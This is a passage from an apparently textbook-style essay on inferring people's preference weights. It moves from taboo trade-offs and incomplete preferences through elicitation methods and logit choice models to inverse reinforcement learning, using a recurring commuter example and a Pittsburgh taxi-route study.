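| First person | Journalist | Improved professor | Professor |
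| Second person | Professor | Journalist | Improved professor |
| Third person | Improved professor | Professor | Journalist |

Plan A is better than plan B for the third person, and the two plans are unranked for the other two people. If the modeller ignores the unranked comparisons, A beats B. By the same reasoning, B beats C and C beats A, which is a cycle. An attribute on which two options are unranked can therefore leave them unranked overall, even if one is better on every other attribute.

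### Trades that people refuse to consider

The commuter hesitates between approval and ease, but people reject some other trades at once. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, observe that people asked to put a price on their children or on acts of friendship find the question offensive, not just confusing. Someone offered a large sum to leave a spouse for a month would typically be indignant, and Raz thinks this is because refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship.

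Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, asked 90 politically committed students to judge five ordinary transactions, such as paying a cleaner, and nine taboo ones, such as buying votes, body parts or the right to adopt an orphan. They classed the students as libertarians, conservatives, liberals or socialists. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 2.68 for the ordinary transactions and 4.48 for the taboo ones. The taboo trades hardly bothered the libertarians, so groups can differ on which trades they find unthinkable.

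In a second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million either on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or on other hospital needs. Some read that the director decided quickly, others that he thought long and hard.

| Director's decision | Outrage after a quick decision | Outrage after a slow decision |
|---|---|---|
| Save Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
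| Spend the money on other needs | 5.14 | 5.71 |

When the choice was between money and the life of Johnny, a sick child, a director who saved him after long thought provoked far more outrage than one who saved him at once. When the choice was between Johnny and another sick child, people instead judged the slow decision less harshly than the quick one (3.18 against 4.37). So people object to weighing a life against money, but they expect one life to be weighed carefully against another.

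These results concern how observers judge a decision-maker. They show that someone with a definite trade-off rate could have good reason to hide it or avoid working it out, but they do not show whether the director had one. A modeller could include this in the outcome, as with Sen's guest and the best chair, by treating "having named a price" as an attribute that lowers utility. Refusing to answer a survey is therefore only weak evidence that the person has no rate.

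Refusals of this kind are also poor evidence of incomparability. Chang points out that incomparability is symmetrical, whereas someone who would not sell a friendship might gladly buy one if that were possible. The people who read about Johnny also plainly thought that saving him was better, but they seemed to reject putting a finite price on it.

Baron and Spranca's *Protected Values* (1997) calls values "protected" when people resist trading them for anything else. Taken literally, such a value has an infinite trade-off rate. In five studies, resistance to trades was associated with anger at the suggestion of a trade, wishful denial that one was needed, and a tendency to consider a small violation as bad as a large one.

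Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested whether people who say that no benefit could justify an act mean it literally. In one experiment, 63 people said whether acts such as causing the extinction of a fish species could ever be acceptable. Some then tried to imagine a benefit large enough to justify certain acts. Among those who did this for half the acts, the share of acts they considered unacceptable whatever the benefit fell from 48 to 34 per cent in that half and stayed at 46 to 47 per cent in the other. In another experiment, which offered more ways to qualify an answer, a similar challenge reduced the overall share only from 57 to 54 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

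Risk made more difference. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause harm, such as the extinction of a wild plant. When people had said they would accept no such harm, they still approved the wheat 43 per cent of the time if the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. At a one-in-ten chance of harm, they approved it 7.5 per cent of the time. An infinite loss multiplied by a tiny probability is still infinite, so someone with an infinite trade-off rate should refuse in both cases. Some of the benefits were also serious matters, such as halving child malnutrition, so these people may have been trading one protected value for another.

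Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held", which seems fair for many of their participants, though not for those who held firm when challenged. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade once someone presents it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred things. *The price of not putting a price on love* (2016) found that people avoided weighing costs and benefits when a purchase involved both money and a loved one, and spent more as a result. They were more willing to weigh them when either was absent. A modeller who treated this extra spending as the value of the better product would set its weight too high.

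### Two ways to relax the model

A modeller who takes a protected value literally can drop continuity, the condition that a break-even gamble always exists. Each option then has a ranked list of utilities, as in Melvin Hausner's theory, and the person compares options lexicographically, considering a lower-ranked utility only when the expected values of all higher-ranked ones are tied. If avoiding extinctions came first and money second, any increase in the risk of extinction would outweigh any sum of money.

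This model fits what people first say about protected values better than how they respond to risk. Treating very small probabilities as zero could explain those responses, but not why, in a further experiment by Baron and Leshner, people with protected values were also less willing to accept a harm the more often it would occur, even when its probability was the same.

For a hard choice such as the commuter's, the better remedy is to drop completeness. Bowling and colleagues note that Robert Aumann developed utility theory without this condition in 1962. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok later proved that preferences that meet suitable versions of the other conditions correspond to a set of utility functions. One gamble is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If some functions give the first gamble a higher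 expected utility and others give the second a higher one, the person does not rank the two, which is different from being indifferent between them.

Let w be the commuter's weight on approval, and split the rest equally between ease and comfort. The totals are then

- bicycle: 0.20 + 0.80w
- bus: 0.55 + 0.05w
- car: 0.90 − 0.80w

The car has the highest total when w is below about 0.41, the bus when w is between about 0.41 and 0.47, and the bicycle when w is above about 0.47. Suppose the commuter's values determine only that w is between 0.40 and 0.48.

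| w | Bicycle | Bus | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.520 | 0.570 | 0.580 |
| 0.44 | 0.552 | 0.572 | 0.548 |
| 0.48 | 0.584 | 0.574 | 0.516 |

She has no settled best option, because each of the three is best for some weights in the range. She also has no single trade-off rate between approval and ease. At one end of the range she would give up 0.75 units of approval for a unit of ease, and at the other about 0.54. She would accept any small trade in which she gives up less than 0.54 units of approval per unit of ease, and refuse any in which she gives up more than 0.75. Between those rates, her values don't determine whether she would accept.

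A person can sometimes choose without a precise weight. If w lay between 0.42 and 0.46, the bus would be the best option at every value in that range, even though the commuter could not rank the bicycle against the car.

The wider range also reproduces the small-improvement argument. Raising the bus's comfort from 0.40 to 0.42 improves its score at every weight, but the car is still best at a weight of 0.40 and the bicycle at a weight of 0.48. Raising the bus's comfort to 0.44 makes it best across the whole range. A modeller can therefore measure how wide the range is by the size of the improvement needed to settle a choice.

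The set of functions fits several of the philosophers' explanations. For Broome, each weight could be one way of making "better" precise. Wlodek Rabinowicz counts two options as on a par if it is rational to prefer either one, so each weight could stand for one reasonable set of preferences. If instead one weight in the range is correct but the commuter doesn't know which, and she considers them all equally likely, she can use the average, 0.44, and take the bus. If there is no correct weight, nothing justifies averaging, and she could reasonably choose any of the three.

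The requirement that all the functions agree also commits the modeller to an answer to a puzzle from Caspar Hare, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Suppose the commuter is offered two gambles on one coin toss. The first gives her a slightly improved bicycle on heads and a slightly improved car on tails. The second gives her the ordinary car on heads and the ordinary bicycle on tails. However the coin lands, she has no preference between the two outcomes. Yet every function ranks the first gamble higher, because it offers the same even chance of a bicycle or a car, with each slightly improved. The model therefore implies that she prefers the first gamble, though philosophers disagree about whether she should.

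The set does not determine how often she will take each kind of transport, so a forecaster needs a further assumption. The forecaster could assume that she settles on a weight each morning, with every value between 0.40 and 0.48 equally likely. She would then take the bus on about 69 per cent of mornings, but this figure comes from the assumption, not from her preferences. A model with a single fixed reward cannot represent the range, and a modeller who sets w at 0.40 to build one attributes to her a preference for driving that she does not have.

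## Estimating weights from questions and single choices

A modeller who has chosen the attributes and a rule for combining them still has to estimate the weights. The two main sources of evidence are the commuter's answers to questions about trade-offs and her choices between options that differ in known ways.

### Asking about trade-offs

The most direct method is an indifference question. The modeller could ask, "Suppose your colleagues fully approve of a very hard ride. If the ride became as easy as possible, how much approval could you lose before you wanted the hard ride back?" If the commuter answers 0.75 units, the weight on ease is three-quarters of the weight on approval. If she gives the same answer for comfort, and the three weights add up to 1, they are 0.3 for ease, 0.3 for comfort and 0.4 for approval.

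Pricing out uses money as the common measure. Drużdżel's lecture slides *Multi-attribute Utility Functions* describe a buyer choosing between cars that cost $8,000 to $17,000 and last six to twelve years. The buyer is indifferent between an $8,000 car that lasts six years and an $8,600 car that lasts seven, so the extra year is worth $600. If every further year is worth the same, the six-year range in lifespan is worth $3,600. The price range is $9,000, and dividing each amount by their $12,600 total gives weights of 0.29 for lifespan and 0.71 for price. That assumption may be wrong, because the buyer answered only about the seventh year and might pay much less for the twelfth.

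The modeller can also ask the commuter to choose between a certain trip and a gamble. The certain trip has full approval but the worst ease and comfort. The gamble gives the best trip in every respect with probability p, and otherwise the worst. The weight on approval is the p at which the commuter is indifferent. Repeating the question for ease and for comfort gives all three weights without assuming that they add up to 1, so the modeller can test the additive form by checking whether they do.

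Swing weighting is the method that the British civil service recommends in the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024). For the commuter, it would go like this:

1. She imagines a trip with the worst level of every attribute.
2. She picks the one attribute she would most like to raise from worst to best. She picks approval, and that swing gets 100 points.
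3. She ranks the other swings and rates each against the 100. She gives 75 to ease and 75 to comfort.
4. The modeller divides each rating by the total of 250, which gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

People give rankings before numbers because they repeat their rankings more reliably than their ratings. The guide also warns analysts not to ignore someone who says their answer depends on another attribute, since the additive form may then be wrong.

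### Why a weight needs a range

The guide advises against asking people how important each attribute is. They may give safety a very high weight, for example, because it sounds important, even if the options hardly differ in safety.

Suppose the commuter sells her car. The bicycle scores 1.0 for approval and the bus 0.6, so the modeller redraws the approval scale to run from the old 0.5 to the old 1.0. A full swing in approval is now worth half as much to her as before. The weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and dividing by their sum of 0.8 gives 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. On the new scale, the bicycle still scores 1.0 but the bus scores only 0.2. With the new weights, the totals are 0.40 for the bicycle and 0.46 for the bus, so she still prefers the bus. With the old weights, the totals would be 0.52 and 0.41, and the modeller would wrongly predict that she prefers the bicycle.

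People do not adjust their weights nearly enough when an attribute's range changes. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives Fischer's results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment: 0.12 for direct ratings of importance, 0.62 for swing weights, and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions. Trade-off questions also gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, by von Nitzsch and Weber, also found too little adjustment with both methods it tested.

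Monat's example of a car buyer shows how much this can matter. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the price scale runs only from the cheapest car to the most expensive, the cheapest gets 10 points and the most expensive 0. The cheapest car then wins by 7.0 to 3.0 over the most expensive, although it saves the buyer only $200 and is the worst or joint worst on every other attribute. With full adjustment, the weight on price would be 0.179 and the most expensive car would win easily. With the partial adjustment that Fischer found for swing weights, the weight would be 0.507 and the cheapest car would still win, by 5.07 to 4.94.

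Monat's remedy is to fix the ends of each scale at what the buyer considers very good and very bad, whatever is on sale, and then ask about importance. Some evidence suggests that people already think this way. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had students weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for a natural gas plant, and concluded that people have plausible ranges in mind and see little reason to change their weights when the list of options changes. But von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on such an intuitive range were no better than the others. A fixed scale stops the weights from depending on which cars are on sale, but the buyer still has to know its ends when giving the weights.

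The best-worst method, a popular recent method that Rezaei (2026) reviews in *Best-Worst Method*, is open to the same objection. A person names the most and least important attributes, then compares the most important with each of the others, and each of the others with the least important, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). A computer finds the weights that make the largest error between their ratios and these answers as small as possible. Ten attributes need 17 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would need 45.

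Rezaei reports that the answers are more consistent than those from an older method that compares every pair. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and Rezaei leaves behavioural validation to future research. The scale is also too coarse for the commuter. Her weight on approval is 1.33 times each of the others, and the nearest answers are 1 and 2. If she answers 1 throughout, the weights are equal, and the car ranks first and the bicycle last. Answering 2 for approval gives weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, which swaps the car and the bicycle in the ranking.

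### Working backwards from choices

Daniel McFadden's approach estimates weights from the choices people make, without asking them for the weights. He reasoned that people with different tastes switch from one option to another at different points as prices or travel times change. The share of people who choose each option therefore depends predictably on its attributes, which lets a modeller estimate the weights. In Access Magazine, McFadden recalls that in 1971 economists had no theory or statistical tools for forecasting such choices.

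Suppose a bicycle trip takes 25 minutes of exertion and costs nothing, a bus trip takes no exertion, and for now nothing else matters. When the bus fare is 3 euros, the commuter cycles on 4 mornings out of 10. When it is 7 euros, she cycles on 6 out of 10. The modeller wants two coefficients, one per minute of exertion and one per euro. (A coefficient is a weight per natural unit, multiplied by the consistency parameter.)

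For any pair of coefficients, the logit rule gives the probability of each morning's choice. Multiplying the twenty probabilities together gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole record. The best estimates are the coefficients that make the likelihood as high as possible. Here they are the ones that give probabilities of exactly 0.4 and 0.6, so

25 × exertion coefficient − 3 × price coefficient = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405

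25 × exertion coefficient − 7 × price coefficient = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405

The solution is about −0.04 per minute of exertion and −0.20 per euro. Dividing the first by the second gives the commuter's willingness to pay to avoid a minute of exertion, which is 0.20 euros. The whole ride is therefore as bad as a fare of 5 euros, and at that fare she would be equally likely to cycle or take the bus.

Twenty mornings are weak evidence for this. The same record would be only a third less likely if she tossed a coin every day than if she chose according to the estimated coefficients. With 200 mornings and the same proportions, the record would be 56 times as likely under the estimated coefficients as under coin tosses.

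The data also cannot separate a dislike of exertion from anything else that distinguishes cycling from the bus, and more mornings would not help, because the exertion was 25 minutes every time. A coefficient of −0.02 per minute plus a fixed bonus of 0.5 for taking the bus would fit just as well, and the price of a minute would then be 0.10 euros.

Conjoint analysis deals with this by asking people to choose between invented options whose attributes vary independently. The modeller might describe trips with 5 or 25 minutes of exertion, a price of 1 or 5 euros, and colleagues who do or do not see the traveller arrive, and use all eight combinations equally often. Hard trips tend to be cheap in real life, but half of them are expensive in this design, so the modeller can see how the traveller's choices change with exertion while price and audience stay the same. The modeller learns little from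 pairs in which one trip is better in every respect, because almost any weights predict the same answer.

When researchers cannot design the options themselves, they have to look for independent variation in the real world. In the crowding study described earlier, the Beijing subway's discount for early travellers provided that variation.

### Why only ratios carry over

Suppose a second commuter cycles on 31 per cent of mornings when the fare is 3 euros and on 69 per cent when it is 7 euros. Her coefficients are about −0.08 and −0.40, twice those of the first commuter. But like the first commuter, she would pay 0.20 euros to avoid a minute of exertion, and her break-even fare is 5 euros. Her coefficients are larger because rain, late starts and everything else outside the model affect her choices less.

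In the logit model, the variance of these outside influences is π²/(6μ²), where μ is the consistency parameter (TFResource, *The Multinomial Logit Model*). Doubling μ therefore doubles every coefficient and reduces the variance to a quarter. Hess and Train (2017) describe the same pattern among individuals, with smaller coefficients for people whose choices depend heavily on factors outside the model.

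So if one study finds a coefficient of −0.04 for exertion and another finds −0.08, we can't conclude that people in the second study dislike exertion twice as much. The modeller should compare ratios, such as the price of a minute of exertion. Even a ratio carries over to another study only if the attribute is the same. In Annaswamy and Nair's Boston survey, avoiding an hour of riding was worth about $22 in a shared car but only $10 in an exclusive one. McFadden adds that people respond more to costs they pay directly, such as parking charges, than to indirect ones, such as a car's depreciation. Dividing by a coefficient for parking charges would therefore give a lower price for a minute of exertion than dividing by one for depreciation.

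### Red buses, blue buses and varied tastes

Under the logit rule, the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on those two options. For the original commuter, the probability of taking the bus divided by that of driving is exp(10 × (0.57 − 0.58)), or 0.90, whatever else is available. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Because of it, the rule predicted that the electric bicycle would take riders from the bus and the car as readily as from the ordinary bicycle.

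The standard counterexample has the same form as the earlier case of the commuter's second, almost identical bicycle. In Bierlaire's lecture slides *Nested logit*, a car and a bus take equally long and only travel time matters, so each has a probability of one half. If the modeller treats red and blue buses as separate options, the logit rule gives the car and each colour of bus a probability of one third. The car's predicted share therefore falls from a half to a third, even though the buses differ only in colour. With the original commuter's totals, the same mistake would raise the predicted share of bus trips from 37 to 54 per cent.

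The mistake comes from assuming that the random influences on each option are independent, which Stata's manual gives as the condition for this property. If the commuter feels like reading on the way to work one morning, both colours of bus become more attractive. One remedy is the nested logit model, which groups similar options and lets them share random influences.

Mixed logit, another remedy, lets the weights vary between people. The probability of an option is then its logit probability averaged over the weights in the population. Suppose half of the travellers value a bus trip 3 points above a car trip, and the other half value it 3 points below. With one bus, each mode gets half the trips. With two identical buses, the car's share falls only to 47 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in the simple logit model, because most of the people who take the second bus would have taken the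 first.

To estimate such a model, a computer draws many sets of weights from a trial distribution, averages the resulting choice probabilities, and adjusts the distribution until the observed choices are as likely as possible. Annaswamy and Nair did this for the Boston survey.

| Coefficient | Mean | Spread between people (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Minute of walking | −0.059 | 0.141 |
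| Minute of waiting | −0.011 | 0.149 |
| Dollar of fare | −0.052 | 0.060 |

People differ widely from the average. If the coefficients follow a normal distribution, as modellers commonly assume, about 34 per cent of respondents like a longer walk and 19 per cent like a higher fare. Some people do enjoy walking, but hardly anyone wants to pay more for the same trip, so the assumed distribution is probably wrong for the fare. A modeller could instead choose one that allows only negative values. The figure of $68 for an hour of walking is one average divided by another, so it may not equal the average of what individuals would pay.

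### Errors and their direction

Knowing whether an error raises or lowers an estimate can be almost as useful as removing the error. The table shows how several common errors would change the commuter's estimated price for avoiding a minute of exertion.

| Error | Effect on the coefficients | Estimated price of a minute |
|---|---|---|
| The model omits approval, and hard rides impress colleagues | Exertion too close to zero | Too low |
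| The model omits comfort, and cheap trips are less comfortable | Price too close to zero | Too high |
| The model omits something unrelated to the other attributes | All shrink together | Roughly right |
| Respondents care less about money they will not really spend | Price too close to zero | Too high |

To see the size of the first error, suppose each extra minute of exertion earns enough approval to add 0.02 to the commuter's utility. A model without approval would estimate the exertion coefficient at about −0.02 instead of −0.04, and the price of a minute at 0.10 euros instead of 0.20. Including approval removes the bias. But if exertion and approval almost always rise together, their separate estimates will be very imprecise, and either could have the wrong sign by chance.

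The error in the last row of the table is called hypothetical bias. If the commuter is only half as sensitive to price in a survey as she is at the ticket machine, the price of a minute estimated from the survey will be 0.40 euros. Hypothetical answers can also err in other directions. Someone who likes to think of herself as a cyclist may choose the bicycle on every card, which would make it look as if she doesn't mind exertion.

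McFadden's team based its railway forecast on trips that people had really made, so its success is weak evidence about whether hypothetical answers are reliable. McFadden later came to favour adding well-structured hypothetical questions to data on real trips, and thinks they greatly improve forecasts for new products. Researchers could test for bias directly by giving people the same pairs of trips twice, once as a survey and once with a randomly selected choice carried out at their own expense. The ratio of the two estimated prices would measure the bias.

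People may understate how much approval matters to them because they don't want to admit how much they care what others think. Suppose the commuter gives the approval swing 50 points instead of her true 100, and 75 each to ease and comfort as before. The weights become 0.375 for ease, 0.375 for comfort and 0.25 for approval, so understating approval also makes the other two weights too large. These weights were correct when the approval scale was halved, but here the scale has not changed. With the original scores and a consistency parameter of 10, the model now predicts that she drives on 77 per cent of mornings instead of 41.

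A conjoint survey is less direct, since she never has to say that approval matters, but she can still choose as if it didn't. Researchers can avoid relying on her frankness by changing the audience and observing what she does, as in the recognition experiments described earlier.

### How people infer one another's preferences

People often estimate each other's weights. A colleague who sees the commuter cycle during a bus strike learns less about her tastes than one who sees her cycle past an empty bus. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested whether such judgments follow the logic of the random utility model.

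In their model, an observer assumes that a person adds up the utilities of an option's attributes and chooses by the logit rule. The observer starts with a belief about how much the person likes each attribute and updates it by Bayes's rule, giving more weight to utilities that make the observed choice more likely. In a simplified example, every candy is worth either 1 or 2 to the person, and the observer gives candy X a 40 per cent chance of being worth 2.

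| Observed choice | Chance that X is worth 2 |
|---|---|
| A bag of X and A over a bag of X and B | 40% |
| A bag of X and A over a bag of B | 45% |
| X over A | 51% |
| X over A and B | 56% |

The first choice is uninformative because X is in both bags. The second gives little information because the person may have wanted A or just more candy.

In the first experiment, 85 students at Carnegie Mellon University sorted 47 cards. Each card showed one person's choice from up to five options, and the students ranked the cards by how strongly the choice suggested a preference for X. The attributes were candies for about half of the students. The other students saw electric shocks to different parts of the body as the attributes, and judged how well the person tolerated shock X.

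The average rankings for candies matched the model's almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.98, even though the model had not been fitted to them. The one difference was that the students ranked cards with only one option below cards with X in every option, although neither kind gives information about X.

Observers also seem to consider other explanations for a choice. A simpler model scored each choice only by how likely it would be if X were the person's favourite, and its correlation with the students' rankings was −0.51. It failed because it gave high scores to choices that almost anyone would make, such as taking four candies instead of one.

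Jern and colleagues also compared their model with a regression on ten visible features of each choice, such as the number of options the person turned down. For candies, the regression did worse than the model even with all ten features. When they fitted the regression to some cards and tested it on others, its average correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.98 for the model.

The results for shocks were less clear. The main model's correlation with the average ranking was 0.90, and a regression with only two features did better. On new cards the ordinary regression fell to 0.69, but a version designed to avoid overfitting reached 0.88, almost as good as the model. Individual students also differed more. In *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp sorted 39 of them into groups with similar rankings. Eight students seemed to judge how tolerable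 shock X was in itself, and twelve whether it was more tolerable than the other shocks. Simple features better fitted the rankings of nine others, and ten belonged to no group.

The second experiment settled a question that psychologist Darren Newtson left open in 1974. Newtson had proposed that a choice is better evidence of a liking for X if the chosen option has few other attractions, and also if the person gave up many attractions to get it. But he could not say what happens when the two principles conflict. Suppose Lee takes a bag of X and A over two other bags with two candies each, while Rachel takes X alone over two other single candies. Lee gave up more, but Rachel's choice contains only X.

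The model predicts a slightly stronger preference for Rachel, because Lee might have chosen the bag for A. Jern and colleagues tested this and seven other comparisons online with 160 people, twenty for each comparison. The average judgment was in the direction the model predicted in all eight. The experiment could not establish whether some comparisons gave stronger evidence than others. A third experiment found that people do not expect others to choose the best option every time, which fits the model's assumption that choices are partly random.

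These experiments show that observers often reason as if other people add up attributes and choose with some noise, but not that people really choose that way, since an observer could consistently apply the wrong model. The experiments also used simple choices between unnamed candies or shocks, and observers had no reason to think that one was generally more popular than another. By contrast, the commuter's colleagues know that most people dislike steep hills, and they have seen her travel to work many times.

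## Inferring weights from behaviour over time

A model fitted to single choices can give the wrong weights for someone who plans ahead. Suppose again that each ride makes the commuter fitter and raises the bicycle's ease by 0.1, and that the modeller sees her cycle on the first morning. If the remaining weight is split equally between ease and comfort, this choice alone implies a weight on approval above about 0.47. But with her original weight of 0.4 and a discount factor of 0.9, always cycling is worth more to her over ten mornings than always driving or always taking the bus. The modeller would overestimate her weight on approval by ignoring the future benefit of getting fitter.

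Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour observed over time. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, deriving a policy from a reward. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) explains that modellers commonly take the reward to be a weighted sum of attributes, which computer scientists call features, so the task is again to estimate weights. A reward is more useful than a copy of someone's habits when the surroundings change. If roadworks close the commuter's usual street, her weights still predict which detour she will take.

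### From optimal behaviour to matching totals

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) assumes that a person behaves perfectly and describes every reward function that would make their behaviour optimal. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the proof. If the reward depends only on the present situation, it is the same whatever the person does next, so it cancels out when actions are compared. The behaviour is optimal exactly when each action the person takes leads, on average, to situations at least as valuable as any other action would. Every action not taken gives one inequality that the rewards must satisfy.

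A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell dealt with this by favouring rewards under which a person would lose a lot by departing from the observed behaviour. This is a sensible way to choose among the rewards that fit, but it adds no evidence about the person.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) set themselves an easier goal than recovering the weights. They remarked that they could drive competently but could not write down how much they cared about following distance, speed or staying in the middle lane. They wanted a program that would drive as well as an expert by the expert's own standards, even if nobody ever found out what those standards were.

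This is possible because the value of a policy under a weighted-sum reward is the same weighted sum of its attribute totals over time. Two policies with equal totals are therefore equally good, whatever the weights. If an imitator's average ease, comfort and approval are each within 0.01 of the commuter's, its average score is within 0.01 of hers for any positive weights that add up to 1. The algorithm works as follows:

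1. Start with any policy and compute its attribute totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the collection.
4. Repeat until the margin is negligible, then mix the policies so that their average totals match the expert's.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the necessary numbers of rounds and demonstrations grow only slightly faster than the number of attributes. But they guarantee only how well the resulting behaviour performs. The weights from the last round may be quite unlike the expert's, and so may the behaviour. Suppose the commuter cycles on a random half of mornings and drives on the rest, and riding does not affect her fitness. An imitator that tosses a coin once in January to decide whether to cycle or drive all year has the same average totals, but would be useless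 for predicting how she will travel on a given morning.

### The maximum entropy model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to choose among the many patterns of behaviour with the same totals. Of all the probability distributions over routes that match the observed averages, they take the one that is otherwise as even as possible, which is the one with the highest entropy. It has the form

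P(route) = exp(weighted sum of the route's attribute totals) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all routes

This is the logit choice rule applied to whole routes, with the consistency parameter absorbed into the weights. It allows for imperfect behaviour, and it rules out the all-zero reward unless the person chooses every route equally often.

To estimate the weights, the modeller makes the observed routes as likely as possible. For one observed route, the logarithm of the likelihood is

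L = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … − ln(sum over all routes of exp(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …))

where each w is a weight and each f is the total of one attribute along a route. Now raise w₁ slightly. The first part of L rises at the rate f₁, the observed total. The logarithm rises at a rate equal to the average of f₁ over all routes, each weighted by its probability, which is the total the model expects. So the slope of L is the difference between them, and the update is

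new weight = old weight + step size × (observed total − expected total)

If the commuter's routes include more approval than expected under the model, the weight on approval goes up. The updates stop when the observed and expected totals are equal for every attribute, so the most likely weights also achieve the match that Abbeel and Ng wanted. When each action has only one possible outcome, L has a single peak, and small enough steps will reach it from any starting point.

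A city has too many routes to list, so the computer works backwards from the destination. For each junction, it computes the sum of the exponentials over all the ways of finishing the trip. The ratios between these sums give the probability of each turn. The computer then works forwards from the start to find the expected number of times each street appears under the model, and adds up the streets' attributes, weighted by these numbers.

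Ziebart and colleagues' formula for uncertain outcomes is an approximation that assumes chance has only a limited effect on behaviour, and it can make people appear to prefer risk. Suppose one street has a guaranteed reward of 1 and another has an even chance of 0 or 2. The formula averages the exponentials of the outcomes, which gives 2.7 for the safe street and 4.2 for the risky one, so it predicts that people will choose the risky street 61 per cent of the time, although both have the same average reward. In 2010 Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey published a version called maximum causal entropy that avoids this problem.

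Economists had reached nearly the same model two decades earlier. John Rust (1987) studied Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and regularly had to decide whether to replace a bus's engine. A worn engine costs more to maintain, but a replacement is expensive, so each decision depends on costs far in the future. Rust applied the logit rule to the long-run value of each action:

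value of an action = utility now + discount factor × average of ln(sum of exp(value) over the next period's actions)

This is what the backward calculation for routes produces when outcomes are certain, apart from the discount factor. Economists call this approach dynamic discrete choice, and it extends the random utility models of the previous section to decisions that affect one another. Rust fixed the discount factor in advance because he could hardly distinguish one high value from another using the data. Someone modelling the commuter has the same difficulty, since cycling on the first morning could reflect either patience or a high weight on approval.

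### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on 25 taxi drivers, whose GPS positions they recorded for 12 weeks. They divided the records, which covered more than 100,000 miles, into about 13,000 trips. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they fitted the model to a fifth of the remainder and tested it on the other 7,403. The road network had over 300,000 segments. They described each route by 22 attributes, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. Each model predicted the route from the start and end of a trip.

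| Model | Distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Logit rule at each turn | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Cheapest route, using that rule's weights | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum entropy model did best. On a geometric average, it gave the real routes almost three times the probability that the turn-by-turn logit rule did. But a model with travel time as its only attribute already predicted 72 per cent of the distance, so the other attributes improved the forecasts only modestly. Taxi drivers at work may also care about little besides time.

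Attributes made the test possible. The modeller could not realistically have estimated a separate reward for each of 300,000 road segments from fewer than 2,000 trips, since most trips missed most segments. With 22 attribute weights, the modeller can use drivers' choices on one street to estimate the rewards of similar streets.

When two of three equally good routes begin on the same street and separate later, the turn-by-turn rule gives a quarter of the trips to each of those two and half to the third. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues count the equal split as an advantage, but if the two routes that share a street are almost identical, the turn-by-turn answer seems better, for the same reason that painting some buses blue should not affect how many people drive.

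*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) reduces the probability of each route according to how many similar routes there are. In its online study, people chose between one route to the left of an obstacle and three similar ones to the right, and the adjusted model predicted the split between left and right better than the standard one. Ignoring similarity also distorts the inferred weights. Suppose the commuter is indifferent to hills, and rides a flat route half the time and one of three nearly identical hilly lanes the other half. The standard model predicts that an indifferent person will choose a hilly lane 75 per cent of the time, so it would wrongly infer a dislike of hills worth ln 3, or 1.10 units of utility.

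### One route with and without an audience

More data of the same kind will not always determine the weights. Suppose that a hard route to work costs the commuter 2 more units of effort than an easy one and earns 1 more unit of approval, and that she takes it on 70 per cent of mornings. Counting effort as a cost, the logit rule gives

approval weight − 2 × effort weight = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85

One equation cannot determine two weights. All the pairs in this table fit her behaviour exactly, but they make very different predictions for a morning when nobody is watching and the hard route earns no approval.

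| Effort weight | Approval weight | Hard route when watched | Hard route when unwatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 | 0.17 | 70% | 66% |
| 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 1.85 | 70% | 27% |
| 1.10 | 3.04 | 70% | 10% |
| 2.00 | 4.85 | 70% | 2% |

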